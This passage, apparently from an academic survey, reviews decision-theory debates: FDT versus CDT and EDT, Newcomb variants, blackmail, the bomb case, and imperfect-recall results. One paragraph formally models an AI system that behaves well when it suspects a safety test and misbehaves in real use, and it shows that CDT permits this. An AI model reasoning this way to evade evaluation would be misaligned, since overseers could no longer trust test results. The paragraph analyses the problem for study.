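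Viger and colleagues answer that a last-minute switch would be irrational because it wouldn't fit the player's psychological history. They hold that a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices have to be consistent over time, and a committed one-boxer who suddenly takes both boxes breaks that consistency. But the same standard would make it irrational for a committed two-boxer to switch to one box. In the game show they use to introduce the problem, one contestant is a philosophy student who takes both boxes, and her choice fits her training and her other beliefs. The requirement of consistency therefore can't settle which choice a player should commit to in the first place.

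They also compare the game to one in which lifting the lid on the $1,000 nearly always opens a trapdoor under the million, and they suspect that few two-boxers would be tempted to lift it. That is surely true, but in this version lifting the lid *causes* the loss, so a CDT agent would not lift it either.

Their view has more trouble when the player can look into the opaque box first. She could then decide to defy the predictor, taking both boxes if the million is there and nothing if it isn't. No prediction about her could be right, so Viger and colleagues conclude that the game is incoherent. That conclusion depends on how one states the predictor's rule. In Drescher's version, the predictor forecasts only what she would do on seeing a full box. It can foresee that she would take both, so it leaves the box empty, and she gets nothing. This version is coherent, and a CDT agent who expects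 to play it still has a reason to bind herself.

The proposal also needs decisions to be hard to interrupt. If every decision ran to its end like a swing, CDT would escape the charge of inconsistency that Demski and colleagues were still making in 2025. But Viger and colleagues allow that a player may change her mind several times after the interview. If she can, she can also foresee at the start that she may reconsider at the boxes, where a causal calculation will favour taking both. She then again has a use for a device that would stop her from reconsidering.

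## Whether any theory never wants to change itself, 2017 to the present

An agent who never wanted to replace or restrain her later self would have no use for a device that stops her from reconsidering. Yudkowsky and Soares think that FDT agents come close to this. As far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems, meaning that its followers would not want to replace it. They offer no general proof, but a simple argument supports the claim. If predictors respond only to what an agent will do, her decision function can output whatever a successor would do in her place, and the predictors will respond as they would to the successor. She therefore gains nothing by becoming a different kind of agent.

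### What makes a problem fair

The stability claim would be false without the restriction to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. For example, a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to people who follow EDT and nothing to anyone else. An FDT agent who expected to meet him would want to switch to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such games are possible, but reply that someone could design a similar game to penalize followers of any theory, so no theory does best everywhere. They add that a game that penalized CDT agents would not be evidence for FDT.

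They also admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, which they would need to test FDT against its rivals systematically. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee's report on their paper, Schwarz (2018) asks what "depends" means in the informal definition. A causal decision theorist can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. On that reading the problem isn't fair, and FDT's success in it doesn't count in its favor.

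An evidential decision theorist can say that an outcome depends on an act whenever the act is good evidence for it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, imagines a predictor who checks only whether people have a gene that usually goes with two-boxing. If the agent doesn't know whether she has the gene, then on the evidential reading the game is fair and one-boxing is the better choice. An FDT agent takes both boxes because the gene doesn't compute her decision.

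FDT does best in most fair problems if an outcome counts as depending on an act only when it varies with the output of the agent's decision function. Schwarz calls this reading "tailored to FDT", and he doubts that FDT always wins even on that reading. So the stability claim is plausible partly because of how Yudkowsky and Soares select the problems it covers.

### Refusing to pay with the letter in hand

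One problem they consider fair is mechanical blackmail, the case mentioned earlier in which an agent can pay $1,000 to prevent a disclosure that would cost her $1,000,000. The blackmailer has written a program that will publish the information, and once it is running, only a payment within 24 hours can stop it. The information incriminates the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she is confident the agent will pay. The agent then receives a letter telling her that the program is running.

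CDT and EDT agents pay when they get the letter, so a blackmailer can safely target them, and they would want to commit beforehand to refusing. An FDT agent refuses without such a commitment, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts the program.

Now let ε be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. People with a policy of paying always get the letter and lose $1,000. People with a policy of refusing get it with probability ε, so on average they lose ε × $1,000,000. In advance, refusing is cheaper whenever ε is below 0.1%:

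| Chance of wrongly expecting payment | Average cost of a policy of paying | Average cost of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Yudkowsky and Soares write that an FDT agent would refuse at 0.09% and pay at 0.011%. The second figure appears to be a mistake for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs much less than paying.

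If the blackmailer misjudges 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing saves only $100 on average. Of 10,000 such people, about 9,991 never hear from the blackmailer and nine lose $1,000,000 each. When one of those nine opens the letter, she knows the blackmailer has misjudged her, the program is running, and $1,000 would stop it. Under FDT she should still refuse, even though she gets none of the $100 saving, which is an average over people who mostly never get a letter.

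If the error rate had been 0.11%, FDT would have recommended that she pay. But the error rate doesn't affect the program, the deadline or the price, so a causal decision theorist will say that it can't matter to someone who already has the letter. A defender of FDT will say that the recipient is choosing how to respond to all letters of this kind, and that the error rate determines how often they come.

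Yudkowsky and Soares also consider whether she would want to switch to CDT temporarily so she could pay. She wouldn't, because she reckons that an algorithm that made this switch would be a tempting target, and she would get such letters more often. So FDT is stable in this case. But she evaluates the switch the same way she evaluates paying, so anyone who thinks refusing is a mistake will think declining to switch is the same mistake.

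Schwarz does think it is a mistake. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never face a similar situation again. He calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane", though he concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. A reader of his blog objected in 2022 that an FDT agent will pay if the demand is small enough compared with the blackmailer's chance of error. If ruin costs $1,000,000, the agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer this reliable is still possible, which is enough for his example.

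### The bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which following the best policy is fatal. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to find out which box she would take. It put the bomb in Left if it predicted Right, and left both boxes empty if it predicted Left. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and it left a note saying that it had predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

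CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, but under FDT she should take Left. A policy of taking Left gives her one chance in 10²⁴ of burning to death, and taking Right almost certainly costs her $100, so Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. She could have gained at most $100 by taking the risk, whereas Garfinkel's version of the case, discussed earlier, offered a million dollars.

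MacAskill uses the case to argue for a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks every plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle. Some Bayesians would say nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, but he answers that a similar principle for people who are nearly certain would work just as well.

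His description leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation showed her an empty Left box, the prediction depended only on what she would do on seeing no bomb, so FDT would allow her to take Right when she does see one. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"* (2026), an essay about the ideas of the online community where much of the discussion of FDT takes place, repairs the case by having the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing the bomb. The essay also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that would take her hours to clean up, and under FDT she should still choose to burn.

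In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski defends this advice by appealing to updateless decision theory (UDT), a more precisely stated relative of FDT. A UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected value according to the beliefs she had before she observed anything. MacAskill had objected that this standard gives absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He argued that, according to her original beliefs, she should order the avocado.

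Demski replied that a policy can assign different acts to different discoveries. By her original beliefs, "order whichever I turn out to like" is better than "order avocado whatever happens", so she should order the hummus. The reply is a good one and shows that UDT lets people learn from experience. The policy chosen in advance conflicts with the best act afterwards only in special cases, such as when somebody has already responded to what the agent would do with the information. Bomb is one of these cases, so the reply doesn't make FDT's advice there easier to accept.

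*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by assuming that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, and argues that one-boxing must then be right in Newcomb's problem. This assumption is harder to rely on in Bomb. If the agent takes Left, she knows that the predictor's simulation gave the wrong answer, so she is deciding in the one case where its output differs from her choice.

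Defenders of FDT can also point out that someone who would take Left will almost certainly never see the bomb. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a case in which the agent does suffer the loss. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep, and a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time simulates what each person would do thirty years after waking. It wakes only those it expects to painfully cut off one of their own legs at that time, even though doing so will by then benefit nobody. Being awake is worth far more to the agent than a leg. Under FDT she should cut it off when the day comes, and nearly everyone disposed to do this will be woken and have to do it.

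This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the fare, so people who think the hitchhiker should pay need to say how the two cases differ. One answer is that the driver did the hitchhiker a favour and gets the money, while nobody gets anything from the leg. That would explain the different reactions, but it would also mean that Parfit's case gives FDT less support than Yudkowsky and Soares thought.

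Some of FDT's defenders give the person looking at the bomb a more direct reason to take Left. They say that she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the predictor's simulation, and that if she is the simulation, taking Left will keep the bomb out of the real box. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so that she knows she is real. This stipulation is enough to remove the doubt from the example. He adds that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real agent, but this doesn't apply to agents who care about more than themselves.

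The essay on commitment theory tries to end the stalemate by dropping the claim that taking Left is rational. Everybody agrees that people should commit themselves in advance to refusing blackmail if they can. The essay proposes that they make one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it acts as an FDT agent does. She takes Left when faced with the bomb, out of loyalty to her earlier self, even though she thinks the act is irrational. The essay's author leaves open whether anybody could keep the commitment when her life depended on it, and ultimately prefers the more usual defence of FDT.

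This proposal is easier to accept than the claim that burning to death is the rational choice, because causal decision theorists already allow that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. But a CDT agent would not make a commitment this broad. She would leave out predictions made before she committed herself, as Son-of-CDT does. The essay answers that hardly anybody has been predicting people accurately enough for this exception to matter. That is true of ordinary life, but the predictor in Bomb is accurate enough and made the prediction before the agent could commit herself.

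### Whose followers do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by claiming that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz points out that this depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received the blackmail letter, those who follow CDT do far better. If we compare whole lives and include how often people receive such letters, selfish FDT agents may well do better. Schwarz would rather compare theories by their results across many kinds of problem, regardless of how people got into them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that measure, but admits he can't prove that the measure is the right one.

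He also doubts that people need FDT to get its benefits. A CDT agent who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one who cares about her twin as much as herself will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If Schwarz had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about other people. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such games practically never arise. The reader who had objected to his blackmail example complained that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategies, which we need to compare decision theories at all. The complaint is fair as a point about comparing theories, but it doesn't count against Schwarz's design.

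Bentham's Bulldog argues that if theories are judged by their average results, the smoking lesion problem favors EDT, because EDT agents rarely smoke and so tend to be healthier. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this argument. If everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke, with or without the lesion, and abstaining would no longer be a sign of good health. So the example doesn't show that following EDT is associated with better health.

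Schwarz's Procreation example is stronger. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would quite probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a better life.

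Readers objected that the father can't have faced quite the same choice, since his own existence didn't depend on what his son would decide. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to *believe* that the choices were the same. If we accept the example, it also shows a limit of the stability claim. The man is content with FDT even though following it makes him miserable. He won't want to switch to CDT, because he will reason that if FDT recommended switching, his father would have switched too.

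### Newcomb's Revenge

In Newcomb's Revenge, the example by Schwarz that the first section introduced, everyone takes both boxes, but the demon has put a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would have taken both in the *original* problem. If both predictors are perfect, the two dispositions pay as follows:

| Disposition in the original problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
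|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Under Meacham's cohesive theory, the earlier comparison of these dispositions favoured one-boxing only if the agent was less than 0.999 times as likely to face the Revenge as the original. If the agent will face exactly one of the two games, the original must therefore have a probability above 1/1.999, or about 50.03%. The threshold is almost the same if both predictors are right only 99% of the time.

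If she thinks the two games are equally likely, the two-boxing disposition has an expected payoff $500 higher, because everyone collects the $1,000 from the transparent box in the Revenge but only two-boxers collect it in the original.

The Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the million depends on a choice in a different game, though Schwarz denies that this matters. The difference may be a reason to judge theories by the original game rather than the Revenge. But it doesn't help someone deciding what kind of agent to become, because the results of both games will affect her.

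Bentham's Bulldog uses a similar box, which pays a million dollars only to two-boxers, to argue that restricting the comparison to fair problems begs the question. CDT agents get the most utility by a causal measure and EDT agents by an evidential one, so FDT agents unsurprisingly get the most by FDT's own measure. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) replies that symmetry arguments count against people who object to the idea of fair problems, and that these people would never examine any other way of making decisions so severely. Someone can invent a hostile demon for every theory, but if symmetry meant treating Newcomb's problem and its Revenge as equally likely, it would favour two-boxing by $500.

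A better reply for one-boxers, which a reader gave beneath Schwarz's post, is that demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. If nine in ten games resemble the original, a one-boxing disposition is worth $900,100 on average and a two-boxing disposition $101,000. This is probably right about our world, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on how people treat each other. In a more hostile world, the same reasoning would support two-boxing.

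How an FDT agent responds to the prospect of the Revenge depends on how much she includes in her model of the world. For each of their examples, Yudkowsky and Soares use the simplest model, one that covers only the problem at hand. With that model, she will one-box in the original game. If she then learns that she will face the Revenge, and the demon hasn't examined her yet, she can gain $1,000,000 by turning herself into a two-boxer.

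If her model includes both games, she doesn't need to change herself. When she imagines her decision function giving a different output in the original game, she also has to imagine the demon in the Revenge making a different forecast. So she takes both boxes in the original game whenever she started out thinking the Revenge was likely enough. This keeps FDT stable but means it doesn't always recommend one-boxing. Schwarz had raised a related worry in 2018, that FDT might recommend an act in one kind of problem because of the advantages of a different act in another kind.

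*Pragmatic FDT, and Predictors as Game Theory* (2026) argues that such results are not mysterious, because decision theory turns into game theory once predictors forecast what an agent *would* do in situations that may never arise. The predictor is then in effect another player, who responds to the agent's whole strategy. The best available strategy can still look irrational in an unlikely situation, as refusing to pay a blackmailer does. The essay also sketches a version of FDT designed to avoid the problems that MacAskill and Schwarz identified. The comparison with games explains why an agent might want a strategy that sometimes looks irrational, but game theorists also disagree about whether it is rational to carry out a costly threat after it has failed.

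Skyrms's observation that a theory may recommend itself in some worlds and not in others therefore applies to one-boxers too. If they expect only the Revenge, a one-boxer wants to change, while a CDT agent is content because she already has the disposition that the demon rewards. MacAskill makes a similar point in response to Yudkowsky and Soares, who would like to see a beloved daughter follow FDT. He would hope that she follows EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, CDT if he knew that she didn't have the gene, and anything but FDT if people burned FDT agents at the stake.

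## When the best policy beforehand is also the best act at the time: formal results, 1997 to the present

No decision theory suits every world, but in many situations an agent can carry out the best plan without ever having a reason to depart from it. According to a well-known result in economics, this is always true if she remembers everything she has observed and done, and nobody predicts her. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, examined what happens when her memory fails. Their work bears on Newcomb's problem because an agent who can't tell which of two decisions she is making is like someone who can't tell whether she is the player or the predictor's simulation of the player.

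### The absentminded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to sleep at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

If he can't randomise, he should plan never to exit, since planning to exit would take him off the highway too early. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. That is better than the 1 he gets from his plan. He now wants to change the plan, although his desires haven't changed and he knew all along that he would reach an exit.

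Randomising improves the plan but doesn't remove the conflict. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so when he finds himself at an exit, he should be 60% sure it is the first. If he now chooses a new value of p for this exit and any later one, he will choose 1/3. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is p = 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 in advance.

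Piccione and Rubinstein found that the conflict disappears if he treats his choice as affecting only the exit he is at, and assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other one whatever he does now:

- **Exit:** 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- **Continue:** 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The agent is indifferent between following the plan and departing from it, so he has no reason to abandon it. More generally, it has been proved that in every problem of this kind, if a policy is best in advance, an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else never gains by departing from it at one point.

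The driver's case shows why. If he raises p slightly, the value of the plan changes at the rate 4 − 6p. This is because continuing instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3p at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p, and (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. When he calculates at an exit, he weights the same gain and loss by how likely he is to be at each exit. These probabilities are proportional to how often he reaches each exit, so they are 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), and his result is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). At the best plan 4 − 6p is zero, so the causal gain is zero too.

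The result depends on how he forms his beliefs. He could instead divide the probability of each possible trip equally among the exits he reaches on it. He would then be two-thirds sure that he was at the first exit, and he would value continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so he would depart from the best plan. Philosophers call this method "halfing" and the method that counts how often each situation arises "thirding". The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether someone wakes once or twice, without remembering any earlier waking.

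Halfing also leads people to accept bad bets. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent will face one decision or two that she can't tell apart. A halfer thinks there is a 50% chance that her current decision is the only one, so she accepts a bet that pays $1.10 if it is and costs $1 if it isn't. If she takes the bet at every decision, she has an even chance of gaining $1.10 or losing $2. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer shows that in games where the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each decision, a thirder who follows CDT always gets the best ex ante result, while a halfer sometimes does not. He doubts that this settles which beliefs are correct.

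Piccione and Rubinstein were also cautious. They saw some appeal in the driver's thought that he would make the same decision at the other exit, which leads to exiting with probability 5/9. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting call for different considerations but that there is no paradox. A causal decision theorist can agree with them on this, since the driver's choice at one exit has no effect on his choice at the other. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended the approach to games with several players and showed that every finite game has at least one solution of this kind.

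In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer applied the result to Newcomb-like problems in which everything that depends on the agent's choice is an exact copy of her. They also showed that a thirder who follows CDT may adopt a policy exactly when no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the ex ante value.

### The player as a simulation

Some of FDT's defenders say the person looking at the bomb can't be sure she isn't the predictor's simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested the same about Newcomb's problem in 2005, and Cooper and colleagues ask how far this uncertainty can reconcile CDT with the policy that is best beforehand.

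Suppose the player gives equal probability to being the simulation and being the real player. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is the real player, it costs her $1,000. By CDT's calculation, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The simulation and the real player each make one decision, and twice $499,500 is $999,000, the full ex ante difference between one-boxing and two-boxing. The player would one-box as long as she gave a probability of more than 1 in 1,001 to being the simulation. An FDT agent imagines changing the prediction and the act together, whereas this player thinks that she controls one or the other and doesn't know which. She also has to care about the real player's winnings even if she is the simulation, and Cooper and colleagues build this in by letting her utility depend only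 on how the whole game ends.

A less accurate predictor makes it harder to say what she should believe. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time. Ex ante, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. Cooper and colleagues imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the player and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the box at random. There is one decision after heads and there are two after tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem:

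| | Probability of being the simulation | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667 |
| Halfing | 1/4 | 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250 |

A thirder and a halfer both one-box here, but only the thirder's expected advantage from one-boxing matches the ex ante calculation. Multiplied by 1.5, the average number of decisions, it equals $499,000, the difference between $750,000 and $251,000. With other prizes the two can disagree. If the transparent box held $400,000, one-boxing would still be the better policy in advance, with an expected $750,000 against $650,000. The thirder would one-box, for an expected advantage of about $66,667, but the halfer would take both boxes because she would expect to lose $50,000 by one-boxing.

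This approach can also work when both boxes are transparent, if the predictor shows its simulation a full box. With a perfect predictor, a player who sees the million and expects to leave the $1,000 is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, so leaving the $1,000 is better by about half a million dollars on average. If she expects to take both boxes, she should conclude that she is the simulation, since the real player would see an empty box. Leaving the $1,000 is then better by $1,000,000. So under CDT she should leave it in either case, even after taking full account of what she sees.

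### Twins and other dependants

Cooper and colleagues generalise this to "dependants", a term they use for anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. A dependence function F gives the probability that a dependant acts in a certain way when the agent's probability of an act is p. For the 75% predictor, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p is the probability that it fills the box if the agent one-boxes with probability p. The problem passes through a series of states, and in each one a dependant acts at random according to its function. Cooper and colleagues calculate ex ante value evidentially, as before.

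Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoff is then 3 if she cooperates too and 5 if she defects. If Theodora defects at least once, Dorothea gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

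F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora acts as though she simulated Dorothea three times before each decision and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of the simulations did, and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea, as a thirder, is 6/7 sure that she is a simulation. The best policy in advance is to cooperate about 88% of the time, and CDT allows it.

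Many dependence functions don't correspond to any fixed number of simulations, so Cooper and colleagues develop further approaches:

| Approach | Dependence functions it covers |
|---|---|
| Treat the dependant as running a fixed number of simulations | Polynomials in the probabilities of the acts that need no negative coefficients |
| Use a series of simulation models that come ever closer to the real problem | Continuous functions |
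| Use simulations that match the effects of small departures from the policy she expects to follow | Differentiable functions |
| Assign probabilities to being each dependant, without any simulations | Differentiable functions |

They call the last approach Generalised Generalised Thirding. Her probability of being in a state s is

P(s) = ρₛNₛ / Σₜ ρₜNₜ

where t runs over all the states in which something acts, Nₛ is how many times she expects s to occur, and ρₛ is a weight that reflects how strongly the dependant in s responds to her policy. When she imagines choosing an act there, she also allows for the dependant responding only partly to it.

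In a second version of the dilemma, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random 20% of the time, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates both times with the same probability, so F(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. The general method still works, even though no finite number of simulations produces a square root. With one suitable choice of weights, Dorothea assigns probability 1/6 to being herself, in which case cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is instead one of Theodora's decisions, cooperating raises the probability of a full cooperation by 0.2, which raises her expected payoff by 0.6. The total advantage of cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates, as the ex ante optimal policy requires.

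The theorem for exact copies also holds for the exact simulation models and for both approaches that cover differentiable functions. CDT allows a policy if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise its ex ante value. Every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition. For functions that are continuous but not differentiable, Cooper and colleagues prove only that some of the policies CDT allows in the simulation models approach the ex ante optimal ones as the models improve.

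### Bad policies that CDT also allows

The theorem is compatible with CDT allowing worse policies as well as the best one. In the 75% case CDT allows only the best policy, because the ex ante value rises steadily as the player becomes more likely to one-box. But in the first version of the twins' dilemma CDT lets Dorothea always defect, which is worth about 2.08 to her, compared with 2.19 for the best policy. It also lets her cooperate 36% of the time, which is the worst policy she could follow and is worth about 1.68. The ex ante value is flat at that point, so she sees no gain from changing any one decision.

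*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which an AI system can't tell safety tests from real use. In real use, the system gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. The tester may first simulate it up to twice, and it gets nothing if it misbehaves in a simulation. Suppose the tester runs the first simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the system behaves well, runs the second with probability 4/5. A system that always misbehaves escapes testing 1/5 of the time, so its expected payoff is 2. The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which has an expected payoff of about 2.43.

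CDT nevertheless allows the system to misbehave every time. If it expects to do so, it is 80% sure that it is in a simulation. Behaving well there would give it a 1/5 chance of going straight into real use, where it would misbehave and get 10, for an average gain of 2. If it is already in real use, behaving well lowers its payoff by 9. The expected change from behaving well is 4/5 × 2 − 1/5 × 9 = −0.2, so it misbehaves. In advance, it would give up as much as 0.43 in payoff to bind itself to the better policy. Uncertainty about being in a simulation therefore doesn't always remove the wish to bind oneself.

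Good policies can also be hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that the policies CDT allows a thirder are exactly those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Computers can approximate such policies fairly quickly, but Tewolde and colleagues note that finding the ex ante optimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They tested several methods of finding CDT policies on 61 problems. In the cases they report where a commercial solver could establish the true optimum, all the methods reached it. But in a larger random problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, the solver found a policy worth about 1.00, while the other methods found policies worth 0.92 to 0.95. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which those methods find a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

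### Poisoned wine

If the dependence function is discontinuous, CDT may rule out the best policy. Cooper and colleagues imagine an agent with a bottle of wine. A predictor poisoned it the day before if there was any chance that she would drink it. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0 and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose she expects to follow this policy. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking it would gain her 1. If she is the prediction, causing the predictor to poison the wine does no harm, because nobody will drink it. So if she gives any probability to being the real agent, CDT tells her to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable beliefs about who she is would change this. The proof requires only that she give some probability to being each exact copy of herself that might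 exist, that she expect such a copy to do what she chooses, and that she give no probability to situations that can't arise under her policy.

The failure arises because the predictor reacts to arbitrarily small probabilities. If the predictor instead simulated her once and poisoned the wine only if the simulation drank, the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, and CDT would allow it. A predictor that observes a limited number of trials can't react as sharply as the one in the example, so this failure may not matter much in practice.

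The results also require the agent and her simulation to randomise independently. Suppose she can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the predictor puts $3 in whichever box her simulation didn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random. With independent randomisation, she can pick a box by tossing a coin and gain 50 cents on average. If her coin always lands the same way as the simulation's, the best policy is to take nothing. But whatever she believes about the simulation, one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of holding the $3. So if she might be the real agent, then according to CDT, she should buy a box.

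### Whether she should believe it

A person has an ordinary reason to wonder whether she is in a simulation if she knows that the predictor runs detailed ones, but not if the predictor is a psychologist with a questionnaire. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps identify with the prediction even then, on the ground that what she might be should depend only on how things behave or function. On this view, if the prediction is certain to match her act, she should treat it as an exact copy of herself.

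This is hard to accept, because a mark on the psychologist's form doesn't deliberate or see any boxes, and the player does both. The probability she is supposed to assign is also partly arbitrary. The 75% predictor could always simulate her, then fill the box 75% of the time if the simulation one-boxes and 25% of the time if it two-boxes. Its dependence function would be the same, but she would now be 50% sure that she was the simulation, and the advantage of one-boxing would be $249,500. This also gives the right ex ante figure, since there are now always two decisions. There is a fact about how many simulations the predictor runs when it really runs them, but when it doesn't, nothing makes 1/3 a better answer than 1/2.

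An agent may also have to ignore evidence about who she is. If twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can tell which twin she is by looking down. Cooper and colleagues point out that CDT may then not allow the ex ante optimal policy, so they let an agent give some probability to being someone whose observations differ from hers. They also leave open why a dependant varies with her policy, so if she thought that a policy of smoking was evidence of a lesion, the same formulas could require her to give some probability to being the lesion.

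Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, and they have found them for a very wide range of problems. These beliefs are sensible for an agent who may really be in a simulation. For a player who faces a psychologist, the theorems specify what she would have to believe to one-box for causal reasons, but they are not evidence that it is true.

### Choosing a rule and ignoring what one sees

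An agent who is sure that she is the real player can still follow the best policy if she changes how she evaluates her options. MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to work out what she has to change. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph also has a node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how that variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's decision D is her decision rule, D̃, which in these problems is the same as her policy. An accurate prediction depends on this rule, while her act depends on both the rule and what she sees.

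In this notation, an ordinary CDT agent and one who acts as she would have precommitted herself to act maximise different quantities:

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]

Updateless CDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

U is her utility, and o is what she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues argue that to get from one formula to the other, she must both choose a decision rule instead of an act and stop conditioning on her observations.

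When both boxes are transparent and she can see the million, she leaves the $1,000 only if she chooses a rule rather than an act and also ignores what she sees. Meacham's cohesive theory requires both changes too. If she chooses a rule but takes account of what she sees, she knows that the box is full, so a rule of taking both looks best. If she ignores what she sees but chooses only an act, the act can't affect the prediction, so taking both is better by $1,000. In the ordinary Newcomb problem she has nothing to observe, so choosing a rule is enough.

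MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories in this way. "Updateful" theories condition on observations and "updateless" ones don't:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Defect |
| EDT | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Take one | Take one | Defect |
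| Updateless EDT | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |
| FDT | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |

These formulas don't give a CDT agent at the boxes any reason to make the changes, because she calculates that ignoring the million in front of her would cost her $1,000.

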